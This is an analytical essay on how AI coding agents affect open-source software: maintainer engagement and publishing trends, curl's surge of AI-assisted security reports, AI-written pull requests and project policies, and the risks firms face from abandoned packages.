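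A new AI-built project can still attract plenty of human engagement when people use it directly and learn about it from press coverage. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications started in the autumn of 2026 to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. At least 61% of its commits (saved sets of changes) list an AI tool as co-author. Within weeks, 2,075 outsiders had filed issues and 876 had proposed changes. A package that an agent installs in the background has neither direct users nor press coverage to draw people in. Engagement on this scale also creates a lot of work for whoever reviews the proposed changes.

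### The experiments with six coding models

The experiments by Koren's group test the connection more directly. In them, packages that coding models often recommended gained downloads but not engagement. Learner calls the download increases large but gives no figures for either effect, and he doesn't say how the researchers chose the packages or measured engagement. Neither the January paper nor the February abstract mentions the experiments.

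Without the design, we can't tell how many of the downloads the recommendations caused. Coding models tend to suggest packages that are already popular, and those tend to grow anyway. A convincing test would need cases where a model recommended one package over a similar one for reasons unrelated to the package's prospects. Comparing two models whose training data happened to include different packages could provide such cases.

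The larger problem is that, even with a perfect design, an increase in downloads with no change in engagement wouldn't show that agents are replacing direct use, which is how maintainers lose in the economic model. If the agents' installations come on top of the old direct use, maintainers have lost nothing. They have the same readers and bug reports as before, plus many silent users who bring neither attention nor income. Download counts also reflect machines more than people, since a company's test server may install the same package again every time a programmer changes a line.

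A fall in engagement at packages that models recommend, compared with similar packages that they don't, would settle the question. Tailwind's documentation traffic did fall, but that is a single project with no comparison group. The experiments, as Learner reports them, have a broader sample but show only that engagement did not keep up.

### What maintainers had to lose

The most common objection to the paper is that most maintainers never earned anything from engagement. Surveys support that factual claim. *The 2024 Tidelift State of the Open Source Maintainer Report*, by a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, found that about 60% of maintainers received no pay for the work, so they had no sales or consulting income to lose. Many of the others draw a wage from an employer, and that wage doesn't depend on who visits the documentation. The funding survey that Koren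 and colleagues cite estimates that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year in total, mostly through such paid work.

Julian Gericke, chief technology officer of LSD Open, told TechCentral something similar: valuable projects often earn money by selling extra features to large companies, or a company hires their core developers. His firm's customers are companies, so he sees the projects they already pay for and is less likely to notice the small helper packages deep in a dependency list.

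The economists count more than money as reward, so even an unpaid maintainer can have something to lose. They write that reward "should be interpreted broadly to include developer discovery and job opportunities". Learner gives his own career as an example. Before he worked in newsrooms, he released a free tool that traced the paths of rivers, and he draws "a straight line" from its success to his job at the Financial Times.

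But the broader definition also weakens the assumption that a user who comes through an agent is worth nothing to the maintainer. Koren and colleagues list downloads first among the ways a project builds its author's reputation, and agents increase downloads. If an employer is impressed by a package with a million downloads a week, the author benefits whether people or machines requested them. Learner's river tool offered a different route to a job than a package that only other programs call, because the public looked at the tool itself. The economists' rule seems about right for a project that sells a product beside its documentation, but it is much too harsh for a developer who wants an impressive line on a CV, at least until employers learn to discount the download figures.

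Employers may well come to doubt the value of open source contributions on a CV. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, told Learner that many people who send in low-effort AI-written changes want to write "Python contributor" on their CVs. He added that people did this with spellcheckers long before. Steve Ruiz, creator of the whiteboard tool tldraw, wonders why anyone should value such contributions. If employers come to share his doubts, honest contributors will lose part of their reward too, even on projects whose users all still read the documentation. AI would then have reduced the reputation they earn by leading too many people to claim credit. The model in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" doesn't cover this loss, because it attributes lost reputation to too few people paying attention.

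Koren puts more weight on feelings, telling Learner that a developer who wants to be popular among humans has little reason to write something that only machines will use. That is probably true of some people, but others write packages because they need them and publish them because somebody else might too. One interviewee in ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* expects some people to stop enjoying open-source work, but says many now contribute who didn't or wouldn't before. If that is right, the number of maintainers could hold steady while the people change, and companies would still lose the people who understood particular packages.

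Tidelift also found that about 60% of maintainers had quit a project or considered quitting. This figure is better read as a baseline than as evidence for the warning, because it dates from 2024, before agents that could build an application from a description were in wide use. Many maintainers were already close to leaving, and even a modest loss of reward might push some of them out. However, people evidently consider quitting far more often than they do it, and the question groups maintainers who left with those who only briefly thought about it.

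Calwyn Baldwin, who leads the automation team at Obsidian Systems, told TechCentral that AI tools have raised the need for engagement. But his reasons concern engagement between colleagues. He worries that junior programmers who rely on AI won't learn how to design large systems, and he wants them to spend more time with experienced staff. Obsidian's juniors and seniors could talk every day without any of them writing to a maintainer. A greater need for contact also doesn't mean that more of it occurs.

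Baldwin says some programmers will still want to understand the code they are responsible for. He is writing about developers in general, but the point also applies to maintainers. If those programmers read a package's documentation after their agent has picked it, they would still be direct users in the economists' terms, and the share of use that goes through agents would overstate how much attention maintainers lose.

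### Whether people have stopped publishing

So far, the number of people starting and sharing projects has risen. It should eventually fall if maintainers are losing enough reward to matter.

Malo and colleagues tracked new packages on four registries. On PyPI, the number of new packages grew by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT. Growth dropped to 1% between December 2022 and January 2025, then recovered to 23% after February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, growth went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. Growth also accelerated on the registries for Ruby and PHP.

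To screen out junk, Malo and colleagues also counted only PyPI projects that issued a second release within 90 days and Rust packages with more than one version. The acceleration still appears in both filtered series. On PyPI, it roughly offsets the slowdown after ChatGPT, returning growth to about its pre-2022 rate, while Rust is growing far faster than it ever did. Malo and colleagues warn that the turning point falls in different months on different registries and that spam or changes in registry rules may have contributed.

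Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, looked at PyPI in March and found no AI boom in new packages. The few spikes since 2020 came from spam and malware. This can be consistent with the recovery to 23%, because a return to the old growth rate doesn't stand out on a chart. Their April update weakened that conclusion, reporting more than 25,000 new packages for March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. The doubling that Socket found on npm, which it dates to May, happened within the same few months.

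Activity on GitHub has also risen. Malo and colleagues report 67% more new public repositories than in the preceding twelve months, and 80% more code uploads in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a previous average of 15% a year.

Much of this extra activity never becomes something another person could use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that successive generations of AI tools had raised commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases, the measure closest to finished software, by only 30%. Even so, a 30% increase in releases is far from a collapse in supply.

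Set beside the two cases in the economists' model, the evidence looks like this:

| | Short run in the model | Long run in the model | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct engagement per user | Unchanged | Falls | Fell at Tailwind and Stack Overflow |
| Developers who build | More | Fewer | More |
| Shared packages | Unchanged | Fewer | More new ones each month |

Neither case fits. The short-run case comes closer on supply, but it assumes that users still read the documentation, and at Tailwind many had stopped. The long-run case is right about the loss of engagement but wrong about the direction of supply. It seems more likely that easier publishing has outweighed whatever reward people lost, and that many of them were not publishing for attention in the first place. Supply may instead be slow to respond, since coding agents have been in wide use for less than two years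 and a developer who started a project in 2023 may carry on for some time before admitting that nobody visits any more. But public questions and documentation traffic have been shrinking for more than three years, and a delay becomes less plausible with every month that more packages appear.

None of these counts show how many maintainers quit. If 1,000 people abandoned packages that companies use and 2,000 beginners published new ones in the same month, the registry would show growth. The newcomers may not adequately replace the people who left. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors for projects that began recently and 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. Part of that gap exists because the older projects have had years longer to recruit, but a firm that adopts one of the newer projects today would still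 typically depend on about four people.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal come closest to measuring upkeep. They grouped the 15,000 Python packages most downloaded in December 2025 by year of first release and calculated how often the median package in each group had a new release. Packages that first appeared after ChatGPT had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those from 2014. However, the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before the current tools existed. The big increase was among popular packages about AI, which had 21 to 26 releases a year, compared with about 10 for other popular packages. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suspect this is partly because investors have been paying many people to work on AI software.

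For a company with old dependencies, the more important result is that packages still receive fewer releases as they age, as they did before AI. Maintainers of popular Python packages have not visibly abandoned them, but agents have not led maintainers to update old code more often. However, a median would hardly move if one package in twenty stopped receiving releases. Black Duck's audits found an average of 1,180 components per application, and one in twenty of those would be 59.

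## How AI-written contributions and fault reports add to maintainers' work

Maintainers may give up if their work grows too much, even if they keep all their readers and income. An AI agent can write a plausible code change or fault report in minutes, but a person still has to decide what to do with it. For a code change, that means checking that it works and fits the rest of the project, that tests cover it, and that someone could maintain it for years. Writing a convincing change used to require learning a little about the project, and that effort discouraged careless contributions. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that AI has removed much of this deterrent while maintainers have no more time than before. The title refers to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which attackers send a website so many requests that it can't serve its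 real visitors.

### One report from arrival to verdict

Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, describes this work in detail on his blog. People who think they have found a security flaw in curl usually report it through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many projects. At first, only the reporter and curl's seven-member security team can see the report, as Stenberg explains in Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that three or four of the seven work on each report, each spending half an hour to three hours, so a single report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of people's time. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his teammates may have only three hours a week for it, and one bad report can use up all three.

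The team first tries to reproduce the fault. This is fairly easy if the report includes a short program that triggers it, but otherwise somebody has to write one. They also check the documentation, since people often report behaviour that curl's manual describes or warns against. If the claim is wrong, most of the time spent on the report has gone into reading a long, confident text and establishing that it is mistaken. The team then publishes the report, as curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires for all reports, valid or not.

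A correct report takes more work to handle. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg lists the remaining steps: judging how serious the flaw is, fixing it, finding out which version of curl introduced it, and writing a public advisory, all while corresponding with the reporter. Each confirmed flaw also gets a CVE number, the identifier that security tools worldwide use for it.

Stenberg doesn't say how long all this takes, but an invented example shows how a team's work can grow even as reports become more accurate, which is roughly what happened at curl in 2026. Suppose a worthless report takes the team five hours and a genuine one takes 20. A hundred reports, of which 5% are genuine, would take 575 hours. If the number of reports doubles and 16% are genuine, the total rises to 1,480 hours, about 2.6 times as much work.

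### How curl's reports got better and the work got worse

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which pays for reports of genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 such reports. About two reports were arriving each week, with eight in one week, but only about 5% of those submitted in 2025 had turned out to be genuine. Afroz and colleagues put the earlier rate at roughly one in six. Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as AI slop, so most of the invalid reports had no obvious AI origin, although he suspected AI in some of those too.

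Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would discourage people from sending in whatever a chatbot told them. In January 2026, curl announced the end of the bounty and moved its security reports to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) admitted in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub was a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

After that the worthless reports largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of the reporters were using AI, and most of their reports were now good. The end of the bounty may have helped, but maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which suggests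 that better AI models were the main cause. Their responses came from an informal social media poll that maintainers with a flood of reports were the most likely to answer, so they don't show how common the problem is.

By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday in mid-May, 18 arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg noted in his weekly email of 18 May that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier. He was spending almost all his working days on the reports, and his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours. He also worried about his teammates. In his weekly email of 5 June, Stenberg wrote that 13 confirmed flaws were awaiting the next release, already more than curl had ever announced at once, and a week later the number had risen to 18.

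The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) says the relief was almost immediate. Some maintainers went on holiday, and the others turned to proposed features and documentation gaps they had been neglecting. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long time.

It also risked delaying the response to a serious flaw, though no harm resulted. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new scanning service, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and graded it high severity, the first such flaw they had published since October 2023. Stenberg thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult, but the team still cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six. Version 8.23.0 came out on 14 October with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities.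 If Tong had sent the same report in early July, it might have gone unread until August.

From 26 October, curl asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. Stenberg explained that the key maintainers were overloaded and that outsiders could help only if they could see the reports. He accepts that attackers can now read about some flaws before a fixed version exists, but only flaws that are unlikely to do much damage. Dismissing minor reports wouldn't work, because researchers can appeal and get a CVE number from someone else. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and owe their customers secure releases.

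According to Stenberg, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, the same number the bounty had produced in about six years.

A project can receive several times as many fault reports while hearing less from the people who use it. Stenberg says AI tools tend to find faults that no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would in practice. The people sending these reports are mostly searching curl for flaws rather than using it to move data. The increase is therefore compatible with the economists' argument, in which they expect user engagement, including fault reporting, to decline.

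Stenberg doesn't mention in his posts anyone leaving curl because of the workload, but curl's security team could share the reports among seven people. A volunteer who maintains a package alone could also take July off, but would still be the only person reading the reports in August.

### What the data from 294 projects show

Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure across many projects, mainly in pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub). They first read what maintainers were saying in 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 threads from a mailing list for open-source mentors. Maintainers complained that AI had brought a flood of poor contributions, many from strangers who sent one and never came back, and that projects were closing themselves off in response.

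To test this, the researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues (fault reports and feature requests) from 294 popular GitHub repositories between 2023 and 2025. They used a statistical model to estimate the usual weekly level of each measure from the first two years and project it into 2025, as if nothing had changed. They then estimated AI's effect as the gap between the projected and actual levels.

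| Contributors | Pull requests, compared with projection | Share accepted, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% |
| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% |

The 18.18% is relative to the projected acceptance rate. Projects accepted roughly four in ten pull requests from one-time contributors instead of the projected five in ten, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

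However, only about 25 of the roughly 520 pull requests per week above the projection, across all 294 repositories, came from one-time contributors. Their acceptance rate was also lower, so roughly 50 more of their pull requests went unaccepted each week. For the average project, that is a small increase of about one every five or six weeks. A few projects may have received far more, and the data end before the surge that Stenberg describes in 2026.

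Nearly all of the increase came from people who contributed repeatedly, a group that can include a project's own staff. In one of the repositories, Elastic's data-display tool Kibana, pull requests rose from an average of 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 a week is about a third the size of the estimated excess for the whole sample. Much of what the study measures could therefore be employees getting more done with AI. Their colleagues would still have more to review, but the company pays them to do it.

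The results are also not entirely consistent with each other. Every contributor belongs to one of the two groups, and the balance between the groups hardly changed, so the overall acceptance rate should have fallen by between 3.45% and 18.18%. The estimated fall is only 1.06%. Projecting each measure separately can produce such a mismatch, and its size suggests that the exact percentages depend a good deal on the model.

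Afroz and colleagues chose 2025 as the starting point because complaints were concentrated in that year and surveys showed that AI tools had become routine by then. They had no comparison group of similar projects that AI had not reached, because hardly any exist, so their estimate also includes the effects of everything else that was different about 2025. GitHub was growing anyway, and a weak job market may have encouraged people to seek contributions for their CVs. Maintainers who had read about AI slop may also have become quicker to reject strangers, which would lower acceptance rates even if the contributions were as good as before. However, many programmers already used AI in 2023 and 2024, so a baseline free of AI might have shown a larger change.

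As a check, Afroz and colleagues reran the model with a false starting point of January 2024. The rerun showed no effect on pull requests, as it should, but it did show one on issues, so issue trends were already changing before 2025. They therefore treat the issue results with caution, including an unexpected 8.12% fall in new issues.

The fall in acceptance among one-time contributors is large and passed the check, so something probably changed for newcomers in 2025. But the study can't establish how much of the fall was due to AI, because the data don't show which pull requests involved AI. A stronger design might compare projects in programming languages that AI models handle well with projects in languages they handle badly.

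### What happens to newcomers

Rejecting strangers' work more quickly saves time now but may leave a project without maintainers later. People usually become maintainers gradually. They use a package, report a fault, fix something small, and after a year or two of useful work somebody gives them more responsibility. Many projects set aside easy tasks for beginners, often labelled "good first issue". An agent can now complete most of these in minutes, so a maintainer learns little about a beginner from a finished task, and the beginner may have learned nothing from it.

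Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, studied this in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under a mentor. They read 194 mailing-list replies and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had chosen an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-written answer. Mentors said they now spent time on checking that they used to spend on teaching, and one organisation had withdrawn from the programme because it could no longer keep up. Xing and colleagues did not speak to any newcomers, so the interviews give only the mentors' side.

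Projects have mostly responded by setting conditions on AI use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 written policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. Most such rules are very recent. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 8 date from 2025 and 84 from 2026.

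Few of the policies shut newcomers out completely. Hora and colleagues found nine that restrict new or outside contributors and three under which the project has stopped accepting pull requests. PocketBase, for example, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators, citing "LLM spam". Rules for closing poor pull requests with little or no review are much more common, appearing 91 times. A beginner's clumsy first attempt can look like careless AI output, so these rules may also deter some beginners they weren't aimed at.

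Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners about possible responses, and the most popular ones required the least work. 73% said they would probably tighten automated tests, and 71% said they would probably close submissions with obvious warning signs without reading them. Only 34% favoured having more people share the initial screening of submissions, which would keep a project open to submissions but require volunteers it may not have. The survey asked what people were likely to do, so it doesn't measure how many projects are under strain.

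Afroz and colleagues warn that a project which closes itself off can look stable for years while it runs out of future maintainers. This is plausible, but their data stop at the end of 2025 and they did not measure recruitment. curl still attracts new contributors. Of the 43 people who wrote code for version 8.22.0, 29 had never contributed code before. Many of them will probably never do so again, but a project needs only a few to stay. Stenberg has no designated successor and opposes naming one. He relies on thorough documentation so that others could carry on without him.

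The form of a rule also affects how much work it creates. Mentors told Xing and colleagues that they found it nearly impossible to prove that someone had used AI, so enforcing a ban means looking for clues. Disclosure can also add work. One mentor ran extra tests on code when the contributor disclosed using AI, and estimated that this added 20% to 30% to review time. A rule that contributors must be able to explain their code is easier to apply, because the mentor only has to ask, which is already part of teaching. The rule is less useful to a maintainer of a small package who has no time for that conversation.

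### Where AI takes work off maintainers

AI has also improved curl. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI scanning tools led to 200 to 300 fixes, perhaps a dozen of them for confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. Curl also runs AI reviewers on its pull requests. On a complicated change, they often find one or two more faults after human reviewers have finished, and Stenberg says in *A human in control* that these are usually worth fixing. Catching them in review also keeps them from becoming security reports later. The AI reviewers don't replace human reviewers, whom Stenberg considers much better at keeping a change in line with the project's design.

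Mentors in Google Summer of Code had mixed experiences with AI reviewers. One thought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was much better than people at spotting subtle bugs and security problems. Another found that an AI reviewer caught syntax errors but missed mistakes that take knowledge of the project's subject to spot. Afroz and colleagues' respondents were also divided, with 48% likely to use AI as a first filter.

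AI tools are still poor at telling an ordinary bug from a security flaw, as three examinations of curl in 2026 showed:

| Examination of curl | Issues reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| Engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November | 45 | 5 |

Of the other 40 findings from November, curl's maintainers judged 36 to be real bugs with no security consequences, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The fix suggested for that last finding would have created the flaw it described. Many findings came with a proposed fix, but a person usually still had to work through the long report and write the correction. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. Curl had asked for this scan, and he was already wondering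 whether to stay in the programme if future results were as trivial.

In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and others studied how access to GitHub Copilot changed the way open source maintainers divide their time. GitHub gave Copilot free to maintainers of sufficiently popular projects, so the researchers compared maintainers just above the cut-off with similar ones just below it. This supports a causal claim better than comparing one year with the next. Maintainers with access spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on project management, and they worked more on their own. Those who took up open source because they like programming would probably welcome this change. But the study covers a period when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and few strangers were submitting work done by AI agents. Spending less time on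 project management is an improvement only if there is less of it to do, and curl's maintainers had far more of it in 2026.

The extra work may be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, replied to Stenberg's April post that AI was clearing out a backlog of old bugs, some of them more than ten years old. He expected several busy weeks or months and then fewer reports than before. Projects that run AI checks before each release should also introduce fewer new faults. In October, however, Stenberg expected no decrease within the next several months, because curl's options combine in an almost unlimited number of ways and AI tools will keep trying them.

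## What happens to firms when nobody fixes a package

Trouble with an unattended package often starts when someone finds a security flaw in it. Suppose a researcher discovers that the package that resizes photos on the insurer's claims page will run an attacker's code when it opens a specially crafted image. She writes privately to the maintainer and offers to keep the flaw secret for a fixed period, often 60 or 90 days, so that users can install a corrected version before attackers learn about it. Security researchers call this period an embargo.

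If the maintainer has left, nobody replies. When the embargo ends, the researcher will normally publish her findings anyway, because somebody else may find the same flaw and users can't guard against one they don't know about. The flaw gets a CVE number and an entry in the public advisory databases. The insurer's scanning tool matches that entry against its list of dependencies and raises an alert. Normally the alert lists the first fixed version and a developer installs it, but in this case no fixed version exists. The insurer can repair the code itself, replace the package or live with a flaw that attackers can also read about in the advisory.

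In the best-known open-source emergency of recent years, the maintainers did fix the package. In November 2021, Alibaba's security team reported a flaw in Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, let attackers run code on a vast number of company servers. Log4j's maintainers, mostly volunteers, released a fixed version about two weeks later, and three more before the end of the year as researchers found gaps in the first. Many firms had a terrible month because they didn't know where they were using Log4j, but once they found it, they could install a fix.

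*The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative and the support company Perforce OpenLogic, found that 20% of organisations had no specific process for responding to CVEs and that 39% of large enterprises struggled to meet their own repair deadlines. Perforce OpenLogic sells help with this problem, so its survey of more than 700 users may overrepresent people who have it.

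The maintainers of "request", an npm package that fetches data from web addresses, retired it in February 2020. Three years later, researchers published a flaw in it that could let an attacker trick a server into contacting addresses it should not reach. GitLab lists every version as vulnerable and advises replacing the package. When a user asked on GitHub whether a fix was coming, the answer was "This CVE will not be fixed." DepScope, a site that rates packages, still showed millions of downloads a week in June 2026. The flaw is of medium severity and many of those downloads are automatic, but a lot of software evidently still depends on the package.

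### When a fix exists but nobody can release it

Somebody wrote a fix for the request package, and OSV (2023), a public vulnerability database, links to it as a proposed change on GitHub. It was never released because the maintainers had deliberately stopped maintaining the package. In other projects, people want to release a fix but can't, because accepting code into a repository and publishing a package on a registry require separate permissions. If the only account with publish rights belongs to someone who has lost the device that generates her login codes, the fix stays in the repository. The insurer's installation program doesn't get the fix, because it downloads packages from the registry.

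Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who studies package registries, points out that packagers for Linux distributions have long patched the software they distribute without waiting for its author. Nobody has that role on npm, PyPI and similar registries, where a package's name belongs to whoever registered it. Nesbitt writes in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* that npm and PyPI have procedures for transferring an abandoned name, but that these routinely take longer than copying the project and publishing it under a new one. Publishing a copy protects only the users who hear of it and switch.

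Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes one such case, in a family of Rust packages that unpack archive files. In August 2025 Edera, a security company, found that an attacker could hide one archive inside another, so that unpacking the outer one also wrote the hidden files to disk. Those files could replace a configuration file and, at worst, let the attacker run code. The flaw was in the original package, async-tar, and in several forks, which are copies that other people developed further. The most popular fork, tokio-tar, had more than 5 million downloads but listed no security contact, so Edera had to track down its maintainers.

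Edera wrote patches and set a 60-day embargo. According to its timeline, a tokio-tar maintainer replied on the day it sent out the report. But when the embargo ended on 21 October, tokio-tar had no fixed version, while two less popular forks did. A maintainer's reply therefore doesn't guarantee a fix. Edera also warned the larger projects that used the code. One planned to switch or drop the package, another didn't use the vulnerable function, and the rest had not replied. Edera's own products contained one of the vulnerable forks but weren't exploitable, because the company had isolated the operations involved. Firms therefore need to check whether a flaw in a dependency makes their own products vulnerable.

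### When an old package holds back a newer one

An unattended package can expose a firm to a flaw in a different, well-maintained package. Suppose the insurer's PDF package relies on an encryption package, which was at version 1.4 when the PDF package's maintainer made her last release. She declared that her package needed version 1.4 or later, but below 2.0. This was sensible because a new major version often changes how a package works.

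Years later, researchers find a flaw in the encryption package. Its maintainers fix it within days, but only in version 2.3, since they no longer update the old series. The PDF package's limit still applies, so the insurer's installation program keeps installing version 1.9, the newest version allowed, which still has the flaw. Raising the limit might take one changed line and an afternoon of testing, but nobody with publish rights is around to release the updated package.

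The effect on the rest of the application depends on the language. A Python application normally has a single copy of each package, so the PDF package would keep everything else that uses encryption on the old version of the encryption package. JavaScript's npm can install two versions side by side, so the rest of the application could upgrade while the PDF package stayed on the old one. In both cases the scanner's alert names the encryption package, and someone at the insurer has to work out that the PDF package is the cause.

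Unmaintained packages can limit developers even when security isn't involved. One developer told Courtney Miller, for her Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software* (2026), that his team could not move its online service from Python 2 to Python 3 until it replaced an unmaintained package central to the service. Another had to include two versions of the same core libraries, which made the program larger and slowed its builds.

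### How many widely used packages are unattended

In May 2026, Nesbitt published a count of how many important packages still have a maintainer. He took the top packages from 16 package managers, ranked by downloads and by how many projects depend on them, which gave him 8,606 packages from 5,874 repositories. He then looked for signs that a maintainer would answer a report. He didn't treat a lack of recent changes as abandonment, because a package that does one small job may need none.

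| Category | Share of repositories | Nesbitt's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 48.8% | Regular commits by people, or a release, in the past year |
| Dormant | 20.2% | Little or no development, but someone with write access closed an issue, accepted a change or committed code in the past year |
| Dead | 12.1% | The owner has archived the repository, or people filed issues or changes in the past year and nobody with write access did anything in response |
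| Unknown | 18.9% | No activity and no reports, so nobody has tested whether a maintainer would answer |

The dead category comes close to what "unattended" means for a firm, but a few dead projects may still be attended, since a maintainer who ignores requests for new features might respond to a private email about a serious flaw. The active category probably includes some unattended projects, because Nesbitt's definition requires only a release in the past year, and he writes that some projects survive on automatic updates alone, with releases that no human has looked at.

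The shares vary a good deal between registries. These percentages come from his counts for five of the larger ones:

| Registry | Active | Dormant | Dead | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 36% | 24% | 11% | 28% |
| PyPI (Python) | 73% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| Maven (Java) | 63% | 10% | 7% | 20% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 63% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Go | 35% | 23% | 20% | 21% |

Nesbitt suspects that part of Go's high figure comes from projects that moved to a new address but can still be installed from the old one. A firm that writes mostly Python is in a much better position than one that writes mostly JavaScript, where more than a quarter of the important repositories are untested.

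Of the 713 dead repositories, owners had formally archived 322, which warns anyone who visits. The other 391 still appeared to be maintained. People had filed issues with 321 of these in the past year, and 243 had received proposed changes, some of them fixes, but their owners had accepted none.

Even fewer people have publish rights. Nesbitt found 1,414 dead or dormant packages for which exactly one account can release a new version. One account is enough if its owner responds, and the owner of a dormant package may. Nesbitt worries more about the dormant group than the dead one because it is larger. In 156 of the dormant repositories, only one person with write access had done anything all year, and the project would count as dead if that person left.

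Across all 8,606 packages, 110 published advisories listed no patched version, or roughly one for every 78 packages. Nesbitt did not count cases where a fix existed in the repository but was never released, so the number of flaws without an installable fix is higher. Still, 110 is small compared with the number of dead packages, most likely because few people had ever searched those packages for flaws.

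### Small, finished and unread

The most widely used dead packages are mostly tiny npm helpers. Three to five million repositories depend on one of them, fast-deep-equal, which checks whether two pieces of data have the same contents. Several similar packages each have about as many dependents. Many of these helpers are around forty lines long and have been finished for years. About a third of the packages outside the active category have no dependencies of their own, so they can't break because a dependency fails.

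For most of the past decade, firms had little reason to worry about packages that nobody fixes. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon searching an old 200-line text-handling package for flaws. Nesbitt calls this neglect "a perfectly good defence" in practice, but it worked only because searching took so much effort. Now anybody can point an AI model at a package for almost nothing, and more people are doing so, either to collect rewards or to break in. The growth in vulnerability reports at curl gives some idea of what can follow, although curl, unlike these packages, has a security team to read them.

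Not every unmaintained package is dangerous. A function that compares two lists gives an attacker very little to exploit. Packages that unpack archives, parse file formats or sanitize user input deserve more concern because they process data that an attacker can craft. A flaw can go unnoticed for a long time in several hundred lines of such code.

AI search could also produce incorrect advisories. Most of what Anthropic's scanning service reported in curl turned out not to be a vulnerability, but curl had maintainers who could reject the false reports. If a package had no active maintainers, some false reports would probably become public advisories, and each firm using the package would have to check for itself whether the flaw was real.

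### How often maintainers leave, and how long users take to react

Miller followed 28,100 widely used npm packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in at least one month between January 2015 and December 2020, and found that maintainers abandoned 4,108 of them, or 15%, in those six years. She counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. The abandoned packages had been about as popular as the rest.

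That is about 2.4% a year, 24 times the illustrative rate of one in a thousand. An application with 1,180 components would have about 29 such losses a year instead of one. The number for a typical company could be much lower, because she left out 7,124 packages with very little activity, which would include many tiny finished ones, and because real applications also use packages from other registries. But her method also misses packages that faded slowly. Even a third of her rate would mean nine or ten such losses a year.

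Users react slowly or not at all. Miller looked at 2,288 public GitHub projects that depended directly on an abandoned package and were still active themselves. For comparison, she also examined how projects respond to new releases, leaving out those whose settings allow the update to install automatically:

| What happened to the dependency | Projects that acted | Average delay among those that did |
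|---|---|---|
| Its maintainers abandoned it | 18% | 13.5 months |
| They released an ordinary update | 17% | 10.5 months |
| They released a security fix | 44% | 8.5 months |

Many of these projects are small, including hobby projects and personal websites, and about half have no stars, so a company with a security department may well do better. Miller couldn't observe closed company code, but in her sample, projects with contributors using company email addresses were not clearly more likely to remove an abandoned package. At any given time, users were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had declared it abandoned as one whose maintainers had stopped work without saying so.

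The effects of abandonment varied widely among the 33 developers Miller interviewed. One found a replacement so similar that the team only had to change the name it imported. Another could not replace a package without "rewriting huge portions of the project". Several reported no meaningful effect, including one whose business had run on an unsupported package for years. Finding out that a package was abandoned also took time, since people had to inspect its repository and judge whether inactive maintainers were taking a break or had stopped for good.

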